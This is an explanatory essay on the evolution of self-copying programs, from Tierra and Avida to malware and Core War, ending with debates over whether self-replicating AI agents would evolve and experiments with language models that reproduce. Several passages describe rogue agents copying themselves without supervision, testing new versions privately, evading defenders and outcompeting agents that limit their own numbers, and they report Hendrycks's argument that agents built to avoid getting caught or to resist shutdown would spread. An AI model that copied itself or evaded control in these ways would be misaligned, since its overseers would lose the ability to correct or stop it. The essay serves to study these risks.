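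With enough errors, a strain that tolerates them better can outgrow one that copies itself faster. A strain's growth rate is σ·Q, where σ is its copying speed and Q is now the share of offspring that work, including those with harmless errors. Wilke and Adami take Q = e^(−αµ), where µ is the average number of mutations per copy and α acts as the share of mutations that are harmful. In their example, strain A copies itself 10 per cent faster than strain B, but 40 per cent of its mutations are harmful, compared with 20 per cent for B. The strains grow equally fast when 1.1·e^(−0.4µ) = e^(−0.2µ), which gives µ = ln 1.1/0.2, or about 0.48, and B grows faster at any higher mutation rate.

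Biologists often picture this as a landscape in which height represents reproductive success and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. The fast strain sits on a tall, narrow peak, where almost any mutation leads sharply down, while the slow strain sits on a low, flat hill. Claus Wilke and four colleagues called the slow strain's victory "survival of the flattest" and tested it in 2001 with digital organisms, small programs that copy their own instructions with random errors.

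The programs competed for processor time, according to Caltech's account of the work. The researchers started with 40 ancestors and evolved two populations from each, one at four times the mutation rate of the other but in otherwise identical environments. After 1,000 generations, they compared the most common program in each pair of populations. In 12 pairs, the program that evolved at the lower mutation rate copied itself at least 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart, and in two of those it was more than ten times as fast.

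The researchers then made the programs in each of the 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The fast program won at low rates in every pair, and the slow one drove it extinct at high rates. This reversal happened even when the fast program was ten times as fast as the slow one.

*Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) repeated the competitions and confirmed the main result, but found the switching point less stable than it had seemed. In the original experiment, the slow program began to win between 0.88 and 3.66 mutations per copy, averaging about 1.4. The original researchers had reused one set of random starting priorities for each pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities for every competition, the average rose to about 2.0, one pair showed no clear pattern, and another pair's switching point fell from about 3.5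 to 0.5.

They doubted that the effect would occur in RNA viruses, which usually have about one mutation per copy or fewer. The Wilke Lab's *Major Results* reports that several groups later observed it in RNA-based pathogens in the laboratory. The effect also appears in another kind of program. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, fatal mutations became less common as the networks evolved, and harmless or slightly harmful ones became more common.

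Wilke and Adami report that a robust mutant has some chance of taking over whenever the strain it founds can outgrow the existing one, even though it starts as a single slow individual among many fast ones. Its own copying speed has little influence on that chance.

For AI agents, this would favour text over code if both changed often. A fast agent might rely on a tightly written program, where 80 per cent of changes are harmful, while an agent half as fast relies on plain-language instructions, where 20 per cent are harmful. The slower agent would win above about 1.2 changes per copy (ln 2/0.6). Bit errors would never reach that rate in files that are checked for errors, but an agent that rewrites its files before every copy could easily exceed it.

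### Why error rates evolve downwards

The mutation rate can evolve. Cells carry genes for proofreading and repair, so a mutation in one of these genes can change how many errors the cell's descendants make. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage with fewer errors usually has more working offspring, and selection tends to lower the rate.

No known organism has a mutation rate of zero. One explanation, which Paul Sniegowski and colleagues discussed in 2000, is that preventing mutations uses resources. *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* notes that repair machinery takes energy and space in the genome. Checking an agent's files takes very few resources by comparison. Calculating a checksum takes a few minutes for a 119-gigabyte file and almost no time for a text file.

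The other explanation is that selection can't act on very small improvements. If a lineage cuts its harmful errors from one in 100 copies to one in 1,000, about 0.9 per cent more of its copies work. Cutting them from one in a million to one in ten million helps fewer than one copy in a million, and in a population of 1,000, chance outweighs a benefit that small. This "drift-barrier" hypothesis predicts lower mutation rates in larger populations. Way Sung and colleagues tested it across species in 2012. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that rates vary about a thousandfold across species, in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

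But population size may not be the whole explanation. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimates that yeast's mutation rate is more than 3,000 times the level at which selection should become too weak to lower it further. The study's figures give a factor of about 2,000 for the bacterium *E. coli*. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, it is also unclear whether the hypothesis explains the differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates.

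Selection can also push the mutation rate too low for a population's long-term good. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) first looked for the best fixed rate in Avida, a computer system for evolving digital organisms. They tested 15 rates, from one mutation per 100,000 copies to ten per copy, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each rate. Populations with about 4.6 mutations per copy ended with the highest fitness, but the lowest rate did best during the first 50 generations.

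Clune and colleagues then let the rate evolve. Whether populations started above or below the best rate of 4.6 mutations per copy, their rates ended far below it, and they were far less fit than populations held at that rate. Those that started at ten mutations per copy passed through the best rate on the way down. To see why, the researchers set two otherwise identical types against each other, one with 4.6 mutations per copy and the other with none. In all 50 runs, the type that could not mutate drove the other extinct in fewer than 40 generations. It could no longer improve, but it avoided harmful mutations, which lowered the other type's fitness before helpful ones could raise it.

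How long a population waits for a beneficial mutation depends on the fitness landscape. If it must cross a valley, passing through several worse versions to reach a better one, the wait may be long, and exact copiers can take over in the meantime. When Clune and colleagues built a simple landscape without valleys, mutation rates evolved to nearly the best value. When they widened the valleys, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell.

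This is some reason to expect that lineages of agents would evolve towards exact copying if their changes were random. But an agent that tests its deliberate edits before copying them avoids much of the immediate harm that eliminated the high-mutation programs in Avida, provided it can tell good changes from bad ones.

### Kowald's deteriorating probes

Eigen's calculation concerns errors in the description, but a replicator's working parts can also deteriorate. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposed that this deterioration would stop self-replicating space probes before they spread far. He took the idea from cells, where structures called ribosomes build proteins, including those in new ribosomes. Even if the instructions don't change, a slightly faulty ribosome may build a worse one, which then builds an even worse one.

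In his model, a probe's condition after n generations is S(n) = qⁿ, where q is slightly less than 1. As its condition declines, a probe takes longer to copy itself:

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d)

Here k sets the speed, and S_d is the condition at which copying stops. Kowald assumed that each generation loses 5 per cent of its function, that copying stops at 10 per cent of the original function, and that the first copy takes 500 years. Under these assumptions, the probes fail after 45 generations, so they never get beyond 225 light years if stars are five light years apart. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000.

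Under the formula, a lineage eventually fails for any q below 1, but how far it gets depends heavily on q. Crossing the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in steps of five takes 20,000 generations, so the loss per generation would have to be below about 0.01 per cent, which is demanding but short of perfection.

A bigger problem is that the model gives probes no way to recover. If each probe passes on all its defects and adds new ones, defects keep building up. But if each probe checks parts against the plans and so passes on only half its defects, new defects of 5 per cent per generation level off at a total of 10 per cent. Kowald accepts that defects can level off in this way and notes that living cells normally avoid the runaway decline. His model also leaves out selection, because it assumes that every probe in a generation is in the same condition. In a real population, the better-made probes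 would copy themselves sooner and reach more stars.

His conclusion therefore depends on an argument about what designers want. Engineers with limited lifespans would care mainly about nearby stars and quick results. They would accept less accurate parts because strict checks take time and equipment, and nobody would pay for probes that could reproduce forever. This may well describe most builders, but a single exception would defeat the argument, as it would Sagan and Newman's answer. The exception could be a more patient civilisation or one that could manufacture accurate parts cheaply.

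*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* responds to Kowald by proposing several layers of error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations. The codes would protect the plans, but the errors Kowald describes are in the machinery, so the probes would also need to measure and correct the parts they make. The generation limit would keep a lineage from deteriorating too far, but only by ending it.

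Kowald's assumption does not fit an agent that copies its own files well, because the software that installs the new agent comes from outside the lineage, so the hundredth copy can use the same installer as the first. His model fits distillation better, because students can inherit their parents' mistakes. If each student kept 95 per cent of its parent's ability and had no other source of training, the lineage would fall below 10 per cent of the original's ability after 45 generations, as the probes do.

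## Programs that mutated, evolved and attacked each other

Since about 1990, researchers have been running self-copying programs designed to make copying errors. In some of these experiments, parasites evolved within an hour. Ordinary computer viruses and worms have evolved far less, even though they have spread to millions of machines.

### Parasites in Tierra

Tom Ray's Tierra is a simulated computer whose programs share a memory of 60,000 instructions. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes starting it with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could only copy itself. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a block of memory that long and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The new program then gets its own simulated processor. Once about 375 programs have filled most of the memory, the system starts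 deleting programs to make room, mainly the oldest and those that cause the most errors.

The system flipped about one random bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions the programs executed. It flipped another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copied, so about 3 to 8 per cent of the ancestor's offspring had a copying error. Instructions also occasionally gave slightly wrong results, such as adding two instead of one.

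Programs in Tierra locate code by searching for short patterns of filler instructions. They cannot overwrite each other, but they can run each other's code. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. A single flipped bit can turn the first pattern into the second. The mutant then measures itself only up to the start of its copying routine, gets a length of 45 instructions instead of 80, and produces offspring without a copying routine.

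These 45-instruction programs could not reproduce alone, but when one searched for the pattern 1100, it found a neighbour's copying routine and used that. These parasites had only about half as much code to copy as their hosts. They did not harm their hosts directly but competed with them for memory. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, and Ray's laptop ran 12 million an hour. When he switched mutation off and put parasites and ancestors together, their numbers rose and fell in the same kind of cycle as Forgan's predators and prey, because a parasite too far from a host could not reproduce.

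Hosts that could resist parasites evolved next. Ray placed one parasite between two programs of a 79-instruction type, and the parasite's descendants soon died out. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance, although 14 others of the same length could not.

Other hosts, which he called hyper-parasites, took over the processors of parasites that ran their code. The ancestor's copying routine returns control to the parasite when it finishes, but a hyper-parasite's routine jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction code. That code measures the hyper-parasite again, overwriting the location and length stored in the parasite's processor. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

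Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, leaving a community of closely related programs. Among these, a 61-instruction type evolved that could reproduce only next to others of its kind, because each program relied on a neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheaters of 27 instructions then appeared between the neighbours, intercepted control as it passed and used it to copy themselves.

Two communities died out after their typical programs had grown from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew, and he suggested that their genomes may have "melted". This fits Eigen's calculation, under which an original that copies itself twice as fast as its mutants can survive an average of only about 0.69 errors per copy. At Tierra's error rates, a 1,000-instruction program averages between 0.4 and 1.

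Nobody rewarded parasitism or cheating in Tierra, and a one-bit error was enough to produce the first parasite. But the parasites depended on a rule that let any program run another's code. Copies of the Toronto worm on weak machines do something loosely similar by using the models of other copies, though the worm's designers planned this.

### New abilities in Avida

Tierra's programs became better at exploiting each other, but they had no other tasks to perform. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test whether copying errors could produce a complicated new ability. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program, in which 15 instructions did the copying and the rest were filler. Each copied instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of being miscopied, and each offspring had a 5 per cent chance each of losing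 and of gaining an instruction, for an average of 0.225 mutations per copy.

Programs received extra processing time, and so reproduced faster, if they carried out any of nine logical operations on numbers from their environment. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-digit binary numbers and marks every position where they agree. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processing speed by 32. The shortest program the researchers could write for it took 19 instructions. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce any of the nine operations.

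After nearly 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. The researchers then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, even though more programs arose in them (an average of 21.5 million per population, compared with 12.2 million). When one or two of the simpler operations earned nothing, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. EQU therefore needed simpler operations to build on, but no particular one was essential.

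Lenski and colleagues traced the whole ancestry of one successful program. EQU appeared at the 111th change in the program's line of descent. A single mutation produced it, but it depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. The change just before it had cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that earlier change, EQU disappeared.

This weakens Drexler's calculation, in which an improvement that needs three particular changes at once almost never happens. Random errors can accumulate many more than three changes if most of the intermediate programs do well enough to survive. But in Avida, the researchers had arranged the rewards so that easy operations led towards hard ones. On a real network, a program usually gains nothing from having half of a new method for getting into a machine.

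### Replicators from random code

People wrote the first replicator in both Tierra and Avida, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started without one. The researchers filled a memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated them as programs in a version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, the researchers joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite itself, and then separated the two strings. Within 16,000 rounds, self-copying programs had taken over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs.

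Takeovers were about as common when the researchers turned off random mutation. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

A later study from the same Google team disputes this. The first study could recognise replicators only once they had taken over, whereas Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a test that could pick out a single one. They compared the original system with simply generating random programs:

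| Source of programs | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Original system of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the original system wrote | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the useful value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

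Random generation finds replicators far faster, but only with a favourable mix of bytes. Gradual mutation also depends on the mix. When the researchers changed one byte in 200 at a time, finding a replicator took 950 million programs with all values equally likely and 1.9 million with the best mix. Knierim and colleagues also limited how much programs could build on pieces they had copied from one another. Replicators still appeared under these limits, but they did not take over.

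What happened after the first replicators appeared is more relevant to AI agents than how they arose, because an agent with gigabytes of weights is not going to assemble itself from random bytes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran 16-byte programs written in the instructions of a real processor, the Z80, on a grid where each program could interact only with its neighbours. The first replicators to spread usually copied themselves two bytes at a time. Later ones, which used the processor's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory, replaced them. A program in this system reproduces by writing over its neighbour, so spreading always destroys what was there.

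In some languages, no replicator arose from random strings. One of them, SUBLEQ, has a single instruction, and the shortest replicator the team managed to write in it was 60 bytes long. A modified version allowed a 25-byte replicator. These hand-written programs spread quickly once the researchers added them. The team suspects that the length of a working replicator is an important part of why none arose on its own.

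### Accidental variants of real viruses

The Morris worm of November 1988, one of the first to spread widely on the internet, got out of control without mutating. Its author, a graduate student named Robert Morris, had included a check for machines that were already running the worm. He expected administrators to fake a positive answer, so he made about one new copy in seven ignore the check. That was far too many, and copies piled up until machines could do little but run them. Thousands of machines slowed down or stopped working. Sagan and Newman had worried about a copying error that would remove a probe's limit on reproduction, but Morris's limit was already faulty in the original program.

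Macro viruses, which were common in the late 1990s, mutated as they spread. They consisted of macros, small programs stored inside Word or Excel documents. Virus Bulletin (1999) describes one way they changed, using a virus with three macros called AutoOpen, FileSave and FileSaveAs. The virus copied all three if it spread when somebody opened a document, but it failed to copy FileSave if it spread when somebody chose "Save As", so the new document contained a virus with only two macros. Researchers called the result a devolved virus. Some devolved viruses could still spread and might lose more macros. Others, according to Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), no longer replicated.

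*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) reports that a bug in Word also randomly corrupted macros, creating thousands of virus variants. Many still worked because the original viruses included error-handling instructions, which often let Word skip the damaged lines. Such a virus could keep spreading as long as one copying command stayed intact.

*Mushy Mutating Macros* counts more than 70 variants of a virus called NPAD, nearly all caused by corruption. Roughly half of NPAD's 100 lines were rarely used and had nothing to do with spreading, so a random error had about an even chance of not harming the virus. Users also created variants of the Johnny virus, which included a macro called vGojohnny that contained only a comment from the virus's author. When users found the name suspicious and deleted the macro, they created a new variant that still worked.

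Some variants were translations made by Word itself. Word 97 used a new macro language and could convert old macros automatically. According to *The Macro Virus infestation*, somebody opened and saved a document infected with the Wazzu virus, probably in a test version, and Word translated the virus, which then spread around the world. The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev examined the dilemma this created for antivirus companies in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*. The obvious way to prepare for such translations was to convert every known virus, but that meant creating new viruses, which the companies considered unethical. By then, accidental changes were a routine difficulty. Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* lists devolving viruses and missing macros among the easier problems.

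Most of these changes resemble von Neumann's change from D to D′, since the virus passed them on but they did not help it spread. One exception was the translated Wazzu, which could run in a version of Word that the original was not written for. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe another, a corrupted variant of the Windows virus CIH that most antivirus scanners missed. The corruption was in a part of the code that the virus did not need for replication. Accidental changes have therefore sometimes given real viruses inherited differences that affected how well they spread. As far as anybody has reported, these gains did not build on one another as they did in Avida.

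### Worms that removed other worms

People, not copying errors, created the best-known rivalries between worms. In August 2003, the Welchia worm entered Windows machines through the same flaw as an earlier worm, Blaster. Welchia deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw, which suggests its author meant well, but its traffic clogged networks. In 2004, Netsky's author made it remove a rival worm, Bagle, and the programmers behind the two worms traded insults in text hidden inside new versions.

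The Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016 and shut down other malware it found on them. After its author published the source code, other people built successors that competed for the same devices and often removed Mirai or each other.

*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares this history to how one plant community replaces another after a fire. Smith lists competition between malicious programs among the causes of change, along with antivirus software and outside disturbances.

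These cases are good evidence that self-copying programs come into conflict when they need a resource they cannot share. A cheap camera has little computing power, and a criminal who rents out a network of hijacked devices wants all of it. But the cases offer little evidence that copying errors start such conflicts. Mirai's successors inherited much of their code, and the differences between them affected which ones spread, but those differences were written by programmers.

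### Why malware has hardly evolved by itself

In 1991, Ray wrote that computer viruses, worms and the programs in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other, could replicate but fortunately not evolve. Iliopoulos and colleagues later took a similar view of existing malware, although they thought evolving malware was possible. As far as they knew, people had engineered all of the more than 700,000 malicious programs that attackers created in 2007.

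Many viruses are designed to change their appearance as they spread, but not their behaviour. This leaves little useful variation for selection to act on, because a defence that recognises what the virus does will work equally well against every copy.

Random errors could change what a virus does, but they usually break it. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that x86, the instruction set of most personal computers, tolerates mutations in only a fraction of 1 per cent of a program's code. In languages designed for artificial life, from several per cent to tens of per cent of mutations leave the program working. They put the ideal share of harmless mutations at 10 to 40 per cent. At that level, a lineage can collect harmless changes until some turn out to be useful together. About half of NPAD's lines were free to change, so it was at least that tolerant.

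Much of the difference comes from the numbers that instructions for real processors often include, such as an exact address to jump to. A random change to an address sends the program to the wrong place. Ray calculated that Redcode, the language of Core War, has about 10¹¹ instructions if the numbers are included, and only about ten if they are not. His own language has 32 instructions and no numbers, so every mutation produces another valid instruction. A jump can still succeed after the code around it has moved, because it searches for a pattern instead of going to a fixed address.

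Brittleness is probably only part of the explanation. The Z80 replicators evolved in a real processor's machine language, although they were only 16 bytes long and the researchers had arranged the memory so that no program could write outside it. Malware also copies itself with ordinary file operations, which make almost no errors, so it rarely produces the variation that Tierra and Avida were designed to generate. Macro viruses were an exception because Word damaged and translated them.

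Iliopoulos and colleagues did not think time was an obstacle. They cite an experiment in which bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and they expected computer viruses to pass through that many generations within weeks. Doing so in three weeks would require about one generation a minute. At 54 minutes per copy, the rate in Palisade's chain, it would take more than three years, and the lineage would have to survive while people cleaned and repaired the machines it used.

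They suggested that to get past this brittleness, evolving malware would need to take in whole pieces of working code instead of changing single bits. Most such pieces would do nothing useful, but far fewer would be fatal than with single-bit changes. A language model can go further by writing a new piece to fit the rest of the program.

### A language model as the source of mutations

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tried this in Core War. The competing programs, called warriors, share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can kill an opponent by placing a terminating instruction in its path. Some warriors also scatter copies of themselves through the memory, which makes them harder to eliminate. The researchers gave a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, a short Redcode manual and an existing warrior,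 and told it to make changes that could improve the warrior. Other software ran the battles and kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, so that several strategies could develop side by side.

Without selection, a warrior that the model wrote in a single attempt beat an average of only 1.7 per cent of human-written warriors. The researchers then ran 1,000 steps of editing and selection against each of 294 human warriors separately. Between them, the resulting warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the 294. But most were specialists, and the average warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent.

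The researchers got more versatile warriors by changing the opponents. In each round, they bred a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds. Over 96 separate runs, later warriors did better against human-written opponents not used in their training. One warrior beat about 80 per cent of these opponents. Warriors from different runs also became more alike in how they performed against various opponents, though not in their code. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

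When a new warrior had to beat only the latest champion, the results often formed cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Testing new warriors against all past champions reduced the number of these cycles by 77 per cent.

The warriors did not have to reproduce themselves. The researchers' software chose the winners and prompted the model for new versions, so the process was closer to selective breeding than to Tierra. Kumar and colleagues argue that random mutation would be much less efficient because most changes to a program in this language break it. Earlier attempts to evolve warriors without language models had mostly worked only in small memories.

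Brittleness is a much smaller obstacle for an agent that can write code, because the agent can make several matching changes in one edit. If a new copy fails to start, the parent can read the error message and repair it, whereas a program that broke in Tierra usually died. The agent also has less need for rewarded intermediate steps. Avida never produced EQU when only EQU earned a reward, but an agent that understood the task could write all the necessary instructions at once.

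The same ability can slow evolution. A model that recognises an accidental change as damage will probably undo it, even when the change would have helped the copy spread.

Testing new versions remains difficult. In Core War, the model's first attempts nearly always lost, and it took 1,000 steps of trial and selection to produce a good specialist, but a lost battle used up only some computing time. A rogue agent could check in private whether a new version of itself starts and copies its files correctly. To find out whether that version spreads better on guarded machines, it would have to try it there, and a failed attempt could alert the defenders to every copy that works the same way.

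## Would copied AI agents evolve? The argument and the first experiments

Researchers built the programs in Tierra and Avida to make copying errors and to compete. Ordinary AI agents aren't designed that way, but Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, thinks natural selection will shape them anyway. His critics think people, or the agents themselves, will control how the agents change too closely for that. Until late 2026, the two sides argued mostly without experiments in which language models reproduced.

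### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reasons from two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in how AI develops.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they will act in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

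For the first premise, he argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Agents will vary because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different uses. New agents will resemble old ones because developers start from earlier versions, or at least reuse their designs and training data. And some agents will spread more than others. An accurate agent will attract more users, but so will one that only appears accurate. A company is also more likely to keep an agent that has become entangled in its daily work than one that is easy to switch off.

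He also cites the example of the chess program Deep Blue, which in 1997 followed rules that people could read. Later systems learned for themselves, played better and were much harder to understand, but developers adopted them anyway.

To illustrate the second premise, he imagines two companies, one whose agent must not break the law and one whose agent must not get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first agent's options and some extra ones, so it will tend to do better, and competitors will copy it. Evolution sometimes produces cooperation, for instance between relatives or between animals that return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people from agents that no longer need them.

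In most of Hendrycks's story, companies and governments do the copying. Copying errors play no part in it, and he notes that an AI could copy itself perfectly. His argument therefore supports the claim that differences between agents affect which ones spread, but not that self-copying will create those differences.

### Selection and redesign in one equation

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

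Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is an agent's trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Δz is the difference between an agent's trait and the average trait of its copies, and E is the average over all agents. The covariance term therefore measures selection, and the other term measures everything that changes during copying, including errors, edits and retraining.

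Suppose half the agents in a population have a rule to ask permission before spending money and leave two copies each, while the other half lack the rule and leave three. If all the copies are exact, the covariance is −0.25 and w̄ is 2.5, so the share with the rule falls from 50 to 40 per cent. If somebody restores the rule in one of every six copies that lack it, the last term becomes +0.1 and the share stays at 50 per cent.

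So selection can act on a population without determining what happens to it. Most objections to Hendrycks amount to the claim that, for AI, deliberate changes will outweigh selection, or that people will do the selecting.

### Domesticated and feral AI

In 2024, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, and a dog that attacks people will often die before it can breed. Selection in this broad sense doesn't generally favour selfishness, because the result depends on what the breeder wants.

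They accuse Hendrycks of using the broad definition to show that selection will occur, then drawing conclusions that hold only when nobody is doing the selecting. In an appendix to his paper, Hendrycks sets the distinction aside because it matters little in biological theory, but it matters a great deal for predicting what AI systems will be like.

Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it regains that control. By this definition, AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because an army could breed them for killing, much as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting.

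They also doubt that AI would evolve in small steps, because engineers can replace large parts of a system at once or borrow an idea from an unrelated one. As borrowing becomes more common, lineages mix and natural selection has much less influence. They add that Hendrycks does not make clear whether the variation would come from copying errors or from designers.

This is a strong reply to a prediction about products that companies sell, but by definition, no one controls a rogue agent. Boudry and Friederich agree that agents copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money would be dangerous for the reasons Hendrycks gives. But they suggest that intelligent agents might plan their own evolution, in which case it would still not be blind.

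Selection between agents would continue even if they planned every change they made. For example, nine of ten lineages might limit their own numbers to avoid attention, while the tenth does not. Unless caution protected the nine well enough, most agents would soon belong to the tenth, even though no agent had planned that outcome for the population. The lineages would have to coordinate to prevent it.

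The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems because people have a different kind of responsibility for what they build than they have towards evolution. That is a good reason to hold whoever releases a self-copying agent responsible for its descendants, but we can't infer from it whether those descendants would evolve.

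### The 2026 argument about evolvable AI

The debate resumed in April 2026, when the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Evolvable AI* separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The three researchers think debates about AI safety have neglected the possibility that AI could evolve.

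They see deliberate redesign as a reason for more concern. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that announced the work, evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. In a scenario described by the news site Stuff, a language model would predict which function it needs to replicate and survive, then find code for it and add that to itself, somewhat as bacteria take up genes from one another.

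Boudry and Friederich had thought such leaps made AI less Darwinian. Both sides can be right, because a population that redesigns itself every day does not evolve the way beetles do, but it gives selection far more differences to act on.

Replying in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that natural selection works as well in computers as in living things. According to his *What Does AI Want?*, the journal later published a commentary by him and a short reply from Müller and colleagues. Both sides regard AI that reproduces freely as the dangerous case, so they disagree mainly about how likely people are to lose control of its reproduction. The copying tests by Palisade and the Toronto group bear on that question more directly than evolutionary theory does.

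### How Hintze's models reproduce

In a November 2026 preprint, Hintze examines whether a language model can evolve once it reproduces. He is the only author, and other researchers have not yet repeated the work. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original programs and ran the experiments, and Hintze checked the code and the results.

Each model inherits a genome, which here is a string of text that works as a Python program. An enclosed computing environment, which he calls the box, takes it through a cycle:

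1. The box runs the genome. The genome must write a second program, the trainer.
2. The box runs the trainer, which builds a model with random weights and trains it to answer the prompt "Let there be life!" by writing out the genome.
3. The box gives the trained model that prompt. Whatever the model writes is the genome of an offspring, and the cycle starts again.

As in von Neumann's machine, the cycle uses the description twice. Mutations arise in the third step, because the model chooses each character at random according to the probabilities it has learned. If it gives each correct character a probability of 99.98 per cent, it makes an error about once in 5,000 characters. A model that has memorised its genome better makes fewer errors, so changes to the genome that affect how the next model is trained can also change the mutation rate.

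The box never inspects a genome or evaluates changes to it. It also stops models from reading each other's files, because a model that could copy its parent's weights would not need the genome.

The simplest ancestor has 1,791 characters and trains a model with about 1.2 million weights. In the three generations described earlier, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies and the rest were broken. To test whether changes pass to later generations, Hintze added 1,027 characters of comments, which Python ignores. One offspring had "evs." instead of "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

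He also gave other language models a description of the box and asked them to write a genome. Five of the nine flagship models he tried produced one whose offspring could reproduce. So did Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, but none of the smaller models he ran on his own machines did. Only the first ancestor of a lineage needs to be able to write a genome, since its descendants only have to repeat the text.

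### The error threshold of the simplest ancestor

The results for the 1,791-character ancestor are enough to estimate how close it was to the error threshold. If Q is the share of exact copies and u is the chance of an error at each of L characters:

Q = (1 − u)^L = 43/60 = 0.717

u ≈ −ln(0.717)/1,791 ≈ 0.00019

This is about one error per 5,400 characters, or 0.33 per copy. With only 60 offspring, the true share of exact copies could be from 59 to 81 per cent, which would put the average between 0.2 and 0.5 errors per copy.

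The original had no working mutants to compete with, so to persist it only had to leave more than one exact copy on average. For a parent with n offspring, the condition is nQ > 1, or uL < ln n.

| Offspring per parent | Most errors per copy the lineage can survive | Longest genome at the measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | About 3,700 characters |
| 5 | 1.6 | About 8,700 characters |
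| 20 | 3.0 | About 16,000 characters |

The ancestor could have survived nine times the measured error rate with 20 offspring per parent, but only about twice that rate with two. These limits are averages, and a lineage with an error rate just below the limit would probably still die out by chance.

Errors also come in bursts. The misspelt file name "ox.tering.model" has four wrong characters in a row, so u measures how often a burst begins. This hardly affects survival here, because one wrong character in the program is usually as fatal as four.

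### Selection for better copying

An ancestor can't improve if every mutation is fatal. For his population experiment, Hintze therefore wrote a longer genome that keeps the model's settings, such as its size and learning rate, in 48 comment lines. A small piece of code adds up these lines and skips any that a mutation has damaged, so the damage shifts a setting slightly but the program still runs.

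He deliberately set the learning rate too low, so only about 5.5 per cent of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies. The population had 100 places, and every model received the same computing budget:

offspring = (budget − cost of training)/(cost per offspring), rounded down

The budget was 40 trillion calculations. Training the ancestor used 15.6 trillion and each offspring used one trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 at random. A lineage could therefore become more common by copying more accurately or by training with fewer calculations.

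At 5.5 per cent fidelity, 24 offspring include an average of 1.3 exact copies, barely more than the one a lineage needs to persist. The population nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 of its 100 members able to reproduce in generations one to three. Then the two deletions described earlier, which enlarged the model and raised its learning rate, spread through the population, and by generation 16 copy fidelity had reached 92 per cent. The deletion that enlarged the model also increased the compute needed for training, so its first carrier could produce only 21 offspring, but the gain in accuracy far outweighed that loss.

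The experiment followed a single population, and a computer failure destroyed the offspring of 39 of its members at the start. The result shows that selection can improve a self-copying language model, but not how often that would happen.
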